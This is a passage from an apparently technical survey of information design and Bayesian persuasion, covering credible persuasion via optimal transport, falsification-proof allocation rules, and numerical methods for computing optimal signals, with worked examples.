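This is at most ω², so the designer can't achieve more than the variance of the state. He achieves it by telling one forecaster the state and the other nothing, since the forecasts are then ω and 0. The multipliers do not involve the prior, so this policy is optimal for every distribution with mean zero. The same multipliers certify every optimal policy, so the two forecasts must add up to the state under any of them. If the state is normal, another optimal policy is to send the signals ω/2 + ε and ω/2 − ε, where ε is independent normal noise with a quarter of the state's variance.

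With more players, Smolin and Yamashita find that informing exactly half of them maximises a natural index of polarisation. In a model of fundraising, a project's expected return is highest when only one investor is informed, because two or more informed investors would compete the returns away.

Certification is sufficient for optimality, but it succeeds only if the primal and dual problems have equal values and both have solutions. Smolin and Yamashita show that the values are equal when the sets of states and actions are compact and the designer's payoff and the players' marginal payoffs are continuous. These conditions do not guarantee that optimal multipliers exist. Many of their applications also have unbounded actions, for which a general theorem would need further assumptions to stop probability from escaping to infinity. They therefore establish strong duality case by case, by constructing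 the certificate. *LQG Information Design* (2023) shows that in linear-quadratic-Gaussian games the dual is a semidefinite programme, and an information structure is optimal if and only if some multipliers certify it.

### Messages that the sender can swap

All these senders can commit to a disclosure rule. *Credible Persuasion* (Lin and Liu, 2022) weakens this assumption. The receiver sees how often each message occurs but not how the sender assigns messages to states. For example, a university may publish its grade distribution while outsiders cannot check who deserved which grade. A disclosure rule is credible if the sender cannot gain by switching to another rule with the same message frequencies, given how the receiver responds to each message.

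One of their examples uses the prosecutor's numbers, with a car dealer in place of the prosecutor and a buyer in place of the judge. Thirty percent of the dealer's cars are good. He earns 2 from any sale, and an unsold car is worth 1 to him if it is good and nothing if it is bad. With commitment, he would copy the prosecutor's signal, pass and sell 60 percent of his cars, including all the good ones, and earn an average of 1.2 per car. But if the buyer sees only that 60 percent of cars pass, the dealer can fail every good car and pass an equal number of extra bad ones. He still sells 60 percent of his cars, now all bad, but he keeps the good ones and earns an average of 1.5 per car.

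The same rule can be credible if the sender is instead a school and the receiver an employer. Suppose the school gets a payoff of 2 from placing a good student, 1 from placing a weak one and 0 otherwise. Passing a weak student in place of a good one then lowers its total payoff by 1, so it has no reason to tamper.

### Why credibility is cyclical monotonicity

Let V(a, ω) be the sender's payoff, and let π be the joint distribution of actions and states that a rule produces. The receiver's responses are fixed, so an undetectable change replaces π with another coupling of the same two marginals. The rule is therefore credible if and only if π solves the classical transport problem with cost −V between its own marginals. From the transport theorem, this is equivalent to cyclical monotonicity:

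V(a₁, ω₁) + … + V(a_k, ω_k) ≥ V(a₂, ω₁) + … + V(a₁, ω_k)

for every list of pairs (aᵢ, ωᵢ) that the rule uses.

With finitely many states and actions, we can check this directly. If some list violates the inequality, the sender gains by moving a little mass around the cycle, which leaves the frequencies unchanged. Conversely, any other coupling with the same marginals differs from π by finitely many cycles. If a state sends less mass to one action than it does under π, it must send more to another. That second action must then receive less from some other state, and so on until the chain closes into a cycle. We can remove this cycle and repeat the argument until no difference remains. So if no cycle is profitable, neither is switching to the other coupling.

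The potentials show that a credible sender acts as if each message carried a fee, and sends each state to the message worth most to him after the fee. A fee of 1 for passing a student works for the school, because a good student is worth 2 to place and a weak one is worth 1, which leaves the school indifferent about passing weak students. No fee works for the dealer, who gains 1 from selling a good car and 2 from selling a bad one. Any fee low enough for him to pass good cars would also make him want to pass every bad car.

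If the sender's payoff depends only on the action, both sides of the inequality add up the same numbers in a different order, so every disclosure rule is credible. The same holds if V is the sum of a function of the action and a function of the state. The prosecutor therefore does not need to commit to a particular investigation, provided the judge knows that 60 percent of investigations return the message "guilty". More generally, a sender whose payoff is v(x) needs to commit only to the frequencies of his messages. However, he is indifferent among all rules with those frequencies, so he has no positive reason to follow the rule he announced, and the receiver has to trust him to do so.

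Lin and Liu support the observability assumption with a game in which the receiver sees the frequencies and her own message. If the frequencies differ from what she expects, she can treat the message as uninformative. The game's equilibrium outcomes are exactly the credible outcomes that give the sender at least his worst payoff from revealing nothing. With a finite population and fixed quotas for each message, the actual mix of states varies by chance. Lin and Liu show that a rule can still be approximated in a large enough population if the sender and the receiver each have a unique best response. Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) study quotas, such as mandatory grading curves, for a finite number of decisions and use optimal transport to bound the errors the quotas cause.

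### Opposed and shared interests

When V depends on both the action and the state, the credibility requirement can rule out persuasion altogether. In the log-uniform example, the receiver chooses the posterior mean and the sender earns a/ω, so a higher action is worth more to the sender in low states. If two messages lead to different actions, a credible rule must therefore send the lower states to the higher action, but the receiver takes the higher action only if its states have the higher mean. Revealing nothing is the only credible rule, and it gives the sender about 1.381, compared with 1.407 with commitment. The signal that is optimal under commitment is not credible because the sender would swap a little of the mass at state 2, where the receiver chooses 1.25, with mass at state 1, where she chooses 1. Lin and Liu prove more generally that, with finitely many states and actions, the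 sender cannot credibly disclose anything useful if his gain from a higher action strictly rises with the state and the receiver's does not, or the reverse.

If the sender and receiver both gain more from higher actions in higher states, and the receiver has only two actions, the sender loses nothing from having to be credible. With more actions, he may lose the whole gain from persuasion. In one of Lin and Liu's examples, the state is high with probability 0.6, and the best signal produces posteriors of 0.25 and 0.75, which raises the sender's payoff from 0.8 to 0.8375. Each message is sent in both states. The sender would gain by swapping some high states that produce the lower message with low states that produce the higher one, so this signal is not credible. No credible signal gives him more than 0.8.

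In a market for lemons, an informed seller cannot credibly improve on silence if buyers see only how often each label is used. Suppose a car is worth 0 or 1 to its seller, with equal odds, and 0.2 more to each of two competing buyers. Without information, buyers would pay at most 0.7 for an average car, so only bad cars sell, at 0.2, and the seller's average payoff is 0.6. Full disclosure would let every car sell at its value to buyers and raise the average payoff to 0.7. But the seller could then swap the labels without changing their frequencies, sell the bad cars for 1.2 and keep the good ones, for an average payoff of 1.1.

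Lin and Liu prove that no credible rule gives the seller more than the best equilibrium without information. Take two messages with prices P > P′, and suppose a car worth ω > P′ to the seller trades at P. If he swaps its label with that of a car that trades at P′, he sells the worse car at P and keeps the better one, gaining ω − P′. Under a credible rule, therefore, every car that trades is worth no more to the seller than the lowest price. If buyers see no messages and expect the same cars to be on offer, they will pay the average of the old prices, which is enough to keep all those cars on the market. Trade is therefore at least as high without messages. In *Persuasion in Lemons Markets*, by contrast, the designer can commit to a rule and can increase trade by disclosing information.

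### Allocation probabilities as transport prices

Tampering can also come from the people whom the information describes. Parents give false addresses to get children into good schools, and firms understate their emissions. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2026), in *Falsification-proof non-market allocation mechanisms*, study a designer who gives out prizes on the basis of a score. An agent with true score s can produce a score t at a cost c(t|s). If α(s) is the probability that score s wins a prize worth 1 to the agent, nobody has a reason to falsify as long as

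α(t) − α(s) ≤ c(t|s) for every s and t.

This is Kantorovich's no-arbitrage condition, with allocation probabilities as prices and the cost of falsification as the transport cost. The designer loses surplus from prizes given to agents below an eligibility threshold and gains surplus from prizes given to those above it. If the marginal cost of exaggeration is lower for agents with lower true scores, the binding constraints connect distant scores. On the range where α rises, the designer's problem is the dual of moving the negative surplus below the threshold to the positive surplus above it at least cost. Lin and Liu use the primal side of the theorem, in which the disclosure rule is an optimal transport plan, while Perez-Richet and Skreta use the dual side, in which the allocation rule is a system of optimal prices. The survey *Optimal Transport in Economics* (2026) cites the latter result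 as an example of using dual variables as proofs.

For example, let scores be uniform on [−1, 1], let a prize for score s add s to the designer's surplus, and let it cost d − d²/4 to raise a score by d. The cheapest transport plan moves the negative surplus at −y to the positive surplus at y. The optimal rule makes the constraint bind between exactly these pairs:

α(s) = (1 + s)²/2 for s ≤ 0, and α(s) = 1 − (1 − s)²/2 for s ≥ 0.

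The rule is S-shaped and rises fastest at the threshold. It gives the designer a surplus of 5/24, which equals the lowest transport cost. Giving prizes to everyone above 0 and nobody below would yield 6/24 if no one falsified their scores, but agents just below 0 would do so.

With squared costs, small exaggerations have almost no cost and many small steps add up, so a falsification-proof rule must give every score the same probability. The constraints then bind between neighbouring scores, and transport theory is not needed.

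Perez-Richet and Skreta also compare their falsification-proof rule with the designer's best rule when he tolerates falsification. In the case that leads to transport, the designer gets more surplus by tolerating falsification, but every agent, whatever her true score, is better off under the falsification-proof rule. The designer's loss from using the falsification-proof rule can be arbitrarily small.

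## Computing optimal signals numerically, 2024 to 2026

Researchers found most of the optimal signals described so far by guessing a solution and then confirming it with a price function. When the state is a vector, few payoffs allow such a guess, so economists have begun to compute signals numerically. A computed signal may not be optimal, but a price function can give an upper bound on its shortfall, even if the price function is not optimal either.

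### A linear programme on a grid

Suppose the state takes finitely many values ω_i, and the sender may induce finitely many posterior means x_j. The unknowns are the masses π_ij that go from state i to mean j. The sender maximises Σ v(x_j)π_ij over nonnegative π subject to

Σ_j π_ij = μ0(ω_i) for every i, and Σ_i π_ij(ω_i − x_j) = 0 for every j.

The objective and the constraints are linear in π however irregular v is, because they depend on v only through its values at the points x_j. *Learning to Design Information* (2026) uses a similar programme for finitely many actions. Its unknowns are the probabilities of recommending each action in each state, and obedience constraints replace the martingale constraint. *Persuasion and Incentives Through the Lens of Duality* (2019) adds payments to a receiver who follows a recommendation. Multiplying payments by probabilities makes the programme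 nonlinear, but it becomes linear again when expected payments replace payments as unknowns.

Optimal prices always exist on a finite grid. *Martingale Optimal Transport in the Discrete Case Via Simple Linear Programming Techniques* (2019) proves this for martingale transport using the strong duality theorem of linear programming, and the same argument covers the sender's problem. The prices can still become arbitrarily steep as the grid gets finer.

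The programme is hard to solve because of its size. With k grid points along each of d axes, for both states and means, it has k^(2d) unknowns and (1 + d)k^d equations. For k = 256, there are 65,536 unknowns on a line and about 4.3 billion in the plane. The dual for a convex price function has only k^d unknowns. On a line, convexity takes one linear inequality per interior grid point. In several dimensions, *A numerical method for variational problems with convexity constraints* (2011) approximates convexity by linear constraints, so minimising the average price remains a linear programme. However, a function that is only approximately convex must be made exactly convex before it proves a bound on the optimal value.

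When the state lies on a line and the sender only pools intervals, a faster method is available. *Optimal Information Disclosure in Classic Auctions Revisited* (2026) defines W(a, b) as an auctioneer's gain from pooling the valuations between a and b. The best total gain below the grid point x_j, written D_j, is the larger of D_(j−1) and the highest value of D_i + W(x_i, x_j) over i < j. The dual variable is a nondecreasing function U with U(0) = 0 and U(b) − U(a) ≥ W(a, b) for all a < b, and U(1) is an upper bound on the gain from any signal that only pools intervals.

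This bound does not apply to signals that pool in other ways. *Explainable Information Design* (2025) defines the "price of explainability" as the ratio of the best payoff from K intervals to the best payoff from any signal with K messages. In the earlier example where the sender earns 1 at posterior means of 0.3 and 0.7, this ratio is 0.6 for two messages and 0.8 for four.

### Why transport solvers do not apply directly

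Many programs for ordinary transport add ε times the relative entropy of π to the cost. Relative entropy measures how far π is from a reference measure, and the term makes the best coupling proportional to

exp[(ζ(x) − p(ω) − c(x, ω))/ε].

Sinkhorn's algorithm adjusts p until every state ships the right mass, then adjusts ζ until every destination receives the right mass, and repeats. Each step has an explicit formula.

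In persuasion, the second step has no target distribution for x, because the sender chooses that distribution. Only the martingale constraint stops the sender from assigning every state to the mean where v is highest, and there is no explicit formula for updating the constraint's multiplier q(x).

Researchers have solved part of this problem for martingale transport, where both laws are given. *Sampling of probability measures in the convex order by Wasserstein projection* (2017) adds a third, iterative step to enforce the martingale constraint. *Convergence of Sinkhorn's Algorithm for Entropic Martingale Optimal Transport Problem* (2024) proves that a three-potential version converges exponentially. In *Exponential convergence of Sinkhorn algorithm for entropy martingale optimal transport*, Kazeykina, Ren and Wang (2026) prove exponential convergence for laws in strict convex order. In *On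 the Linear Convergence of SISTA for Entropic Martingale Optimal Transport*, Bifronte, Ley and Sylvestre (2026) replace the exact third step with a single gradient step and obtain a linear rate in any dimension.

Rounding two given laws to a grid can also break the convex order between them, and then no martingale coupling exists. *Computational Methods for Martingale Optimal Transport problems* (2017) therefore relaxes the martingale constraint as well as discretising the laws. The sender does not face this problem if every state is also a candidate mean, because he can then fully reveal the state.

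One can add the entropy term to the sender's own programme. The potential ζ then drops out, and the best coupling is

π(x, ω) = μ0(ω) exp[(v(x) + q(x)(ω − x) − p(ω))/ε],

where p(ω) = ε log Σ_x exp[(v(x) + q(x)(ω − x))/ε]. This p is a smoothed version of the maximum that defines the price function. It is never below that maximum and exceeds it by at most ε log M, where M is the number of candidate means. The dual becomes the minimisation of a smooth convex function of q alone, and every q tried along the way gives an upper bound for the grid problem. But each evaluation still involves all 4.3 billion pairs in the plane.

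### Moving a few cells

Justiniano, Kleiner and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-Regularized Optimal Transport in Information Design*, avoid the large programme by searching only over power diagrams, with one message per cell. If cell i has prior mass m_i and mean b_i, the sender earns Σ m_i v(b_i). The martingale constraint holds automatically because each message's posterior mean is the mean of its cell. A diagram with 12 cells in the plane has only 36 parameters, since each cell has a site s_i with two coordinates and a weight w_i.

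As sites and weights move, cells appear, vanish and change neighbours, which makes the search combinatorial. Entropy removes this difficulty. For given sites and masses, the power diagram solves a transport problem with squared distance as the cost. Justiniano and colleagues add ε times the relative entropy, write down the Lagrangian, and set its derivative with respect to the coupling to zero. The density of the coupling is then

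exp[(w_i + f(ω) − |ω − s_i|²)/ε],

where w_i and −f(ω) are Kantorovich's ζ and p for squared distance. (They are not the sender's prices.) Since each state must ship all its mass, f is determined by the weights, and state ω sends message i with probability

σ_i(ω) = exp[(w_i − |ω − s_i|²)/ε] / Σ_j exp[(w_j − |ω − s_j|²)/ε].

Deep inside cell i, this probability is almost 1, and near a border it shifts smoothly from one message to the next. As ε tends to zero, the borders become sharp again.

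Each iteration computes these probabilities at every grid point, then the masses and means of the messages, and then the gradient of the payoff with respect to the sites and weights. It moves both uphill with Adam, a standard gradient method. The gradient has a simple interpretation. Let T_j be the tangent to v at b_j. The derivative of the payoff with respect to w_k simplifies to

(1/ε) ∫ σ_k(ω) [T_k(ω) − Σ_j σ_j(ω)T_j(ω)] dμ0(ω).

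Cell k therefore grows if the states near its border have a higher value on the cell's tangent than on the average of the tangents they are currently assigned to. The guess-and-verify procedure uses the same rule, assigning every state to its highest tangent.

The smoothed rule is a signal that randomises near the borders, and the b_i are its true posterior means. Its payoff is therefore a lower bound on the sender's value for any ε. This also holds on a grid if the prior is uniform, because the mean of each grid square is its centre.

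Sites can also drift away or merge during the ascent. To prevent this, Justiniano and colleagues subtract η times a penalty that rises when sites are far from their states or close to each other. They prove that if v is continuous and η is positive, then as ε goes to zero, a subsequence of the maximisers converges to a maximiser of the penalised problem with sharp cells. This also holds if the grid becomes finer at the same time. The theorems give no convergence rate, and they concern global maximisers, whereas gradient ascent may stop at a local one. Most of the experiments set η to zero, which the theorems do not cover.

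### What the restriction can miss

In the 2025 version of their paper, Justiniano and colleagues acknowledge that allowing only one message per cell may lose value. They conjecture that using only power diagrams loses essentially nothing, because the signals that are uniquely optimal for some payoff come arbitrarily close to every extreme point.

One of their experiments shows why "essentially" is needed. The state is uniform on the unit square, and v has equal peaks at (1/4, 3/4), (3/4, 3/4) and (1/2, 1/4). The sender can reach a peak in every state by using one signal for the lower half of the square and one for each upper quarter. These three cells do not form a power diagram, for the same reason as the three rectangles in the earlier example from *The Extreme Points of Fusions*. As η falls from 0.1 to 0.00001, the computed diagrams approach this partition. Their three cells meet near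 the centre, where the lower cell's angle tends to 180 degrees.

*Bins* (2026) describes such partitions as hierarchical power diagrams, which divide the space into the cells of a power diagram and then divide those cells again. On a line, hierarchical power diagrams are also ordinary power diagrams, because every division into intervals is a power diagram.

In another experiment, v is concave, so revealing nothing is optimal. The algorithm starts with several cells and finds this solution by moving sites out of the square or making one weight larger than the rest. A third experiment varies ε by a factor of 125. Larger values blur the borders but hardly change the arrangement of the cells.

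### A seller of two products

In the main application, a seller knows the qualities of two products, each uniform on [0, 2]. The buyer knows her value per unit of quality for each product, each uniform on [0, 1]. Prices are fixed, and the seller decides what to disclose about quality. The computations use a 256 × 256 grid and start from 12 cells.

| Buyer | Prices | No disclosure | Full disclosure | Computed signal |
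|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants one product | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.2833 | 0.3153 |
| Wants one product | 1 and 1.5 | 0 | 0.1977 | 0.2175 |
| Wants one product | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.1534 | 0.1716 |
| May buy both | 1 and 1, both for 2 | 0 | 0.3069 | 0.3432 |
| May buy both | 1 and 1, both for 1.25 | 0.3516 | 0.4578 | 0.5215 |
| May buy both | 1 and 1, both for 1 | 0.5000 | 0.6417 | 0.6577 |

In the cases where disclosing nothing earns nothing, this is because expected quality is 1 and no buyer values a unit of quality at more than 1. If the buyer wants one product, the best diagram has at most four cells, which roughly tell her whether each product is good. She never buys in the cell where both are poor. As the second product's price rises, the message recommending it has to imply a higher quality, and at a price of 2 only two cells remain. If the buyer may want both products, there can be as many as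 seven cells.

The computed signals earn about 10 to 14 percent more than full disclosure in most cases, but only 2.5 percent more when the discount for buying both is largest. Information also matters less when no product can be very bad. With prices of 1 and 1.25 and a minimum quality of 1.25, the best signal reveals nothing. It earns about 3 percent more than full disclosure, according to the reported revenues. (The paper prints 11.86 percent, but that row of percentages repeats the one for a different table.)

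### What a feasible price proves

These experiments compare the computed signal only with other signals, whose payoffs are lower bounds on the sender's value. Such comparisons can show that the computed signal is better than a simple one, but not that it is close to optimal. A price function can show this because, by weak duality, the average of any feasible p is at least the sender's value. The gap between this average and the computed signal's payoff is therefore an upper bound on how far that payoff is below the optimum.

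A small example shows how this works. Let the state be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let v(x) = x²(3 − x)/4. Suppose the grid allows only the posterior means 0, 1 and 2. At these points v(x) = x/2, so every signal earns 1/2, and the grid's dual solution is p(ω) = ω/2. This price is not feasible between the grid points, since v(3/2) = 27/32 is more than 3/4. The excess is

v(x) − x/2 = x(x − 1)(2 − x)/4,

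which is never above 0.097. Adding 0.097 to every price makes p feasible and raises its average to 0.597. The sender's value is therefore between 0.5 and 0.597.

Now add the means 1/2 and 3/2 to the grid. The best signal reveals state 0 and pools the other two at 3/2, which earns 2/3 × 27/32 = 9/16. The price 9ω/16 has the same average, and it is feasible everywhere because

9x/16 − v(x) = x(2x − 3)²/16 ≥ 0.

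The gap is now zero, so no finer grid could improve the signal. More generally, suppose that v and a convex function p on a line both have slopes of at most L in absolute value, and that p is at least v at every grid point. Then adding L times the grid spacing to p makes it feasible.

The same test works for the seller. At a price of 2, the second product never sells, so revenue depends only on the first product's expected quality x₁ and equals 1 − 1/x₁ when x₁ is above 1. The tangent at x₁ = √2 gives the price function max(0, ω₁/2 − √2 + 1), whose average is 3 − 2√2, or 0.1716. The computed signal is therefore optimal to the four digits reported. If the buyer may want both products and gets no discount, the problem is two copies of this one, with a maximum of 0.3431. The reported 0.3432 slightly exceeds that maximum, so its last digit is presumably numerical error.

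When the buyer wants one product and both cost 1, revenue is

v(x) = 1 − min(1, 1/x₁) · min(1, 1/x₂).

The function v is concave where both expected qualities are above 1, and where only one is, v is a concave function of that quality. The maximum of zero, the tangent plane to v at (1.385, 1.385), and the tangents to 1 − 1/x₁ and 1 − 1/x₂ at 1.44 is therefore convex and never below v. Its average is 0.3153, the same as the computed revenue, so no signal can do noticeably better, whatever the shape of its pools. The two restrictions therefore do not reduce the seller's revenue here.

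### When no source sees the whole state

Jia, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Persuasion by Parts*, study a problem where even the grid is too large to compute with. The receiver cares about the sum of n independent numbers, each with its own source that cannot see the others. For example, a vendor might set the grading rules for suppliers that each test one component of a system. The sum can take exponentially many values, and computing the probability that it exceeds a threshold is #P-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist.

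Suppose two sources each observe a number that is independently 1 or −2 with equal odds, and the receiver acts if the expected sum is at least 0. A sender who sees both numbers can pool every case except (−2, −2), so the receiver acts with probability 3/4. The price function (ω + 4)/4 on the possible sums −4, −1 and 2 proves that this is the maximum. If the sources must signal separately, the maximum is 3/5, reached when one source reveals nothing and the other pools all of its 1s with a fifth of its −2s. The price function still gives a valid upper bound in this case, and the gap of 0.15 comes from requiring separate signals, not from an error in the signal.

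Jia and colleagues prove that if a sender who sees everything can get the receiver to act with probability r, separate sources can do so with probability at least r²/36, however many there are. In their construction, each source pools its highest values so rarely that usually at most one source pools. The pooling probabilities add up to r/6. When a source pools, the other sources' values are high enough with probability at least r/3, and another source also pools with probability at most r/6. The receiver therefore acts with probability at least (r/6)(r/3 − r/6) = r²/36. If the sources cannot pool that much, revealing everything achieves the bound.

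To compute the signal, the algorithm adds the numbers one at a time and rounds the tail probabilities of the running sum down to powers of a number slightly above 1, which keeps the list of values short. The running time is polynomial in the size of the input and 1/δ, and the guarantee is multiplied by 1 − δ. If the receiver's probability of acting is any nondecreasing function of the expected sum, the constant becomes 1/144. The guarantee is for the worst case and can be far below what is possible, and in the two-source example it is only 1/64.
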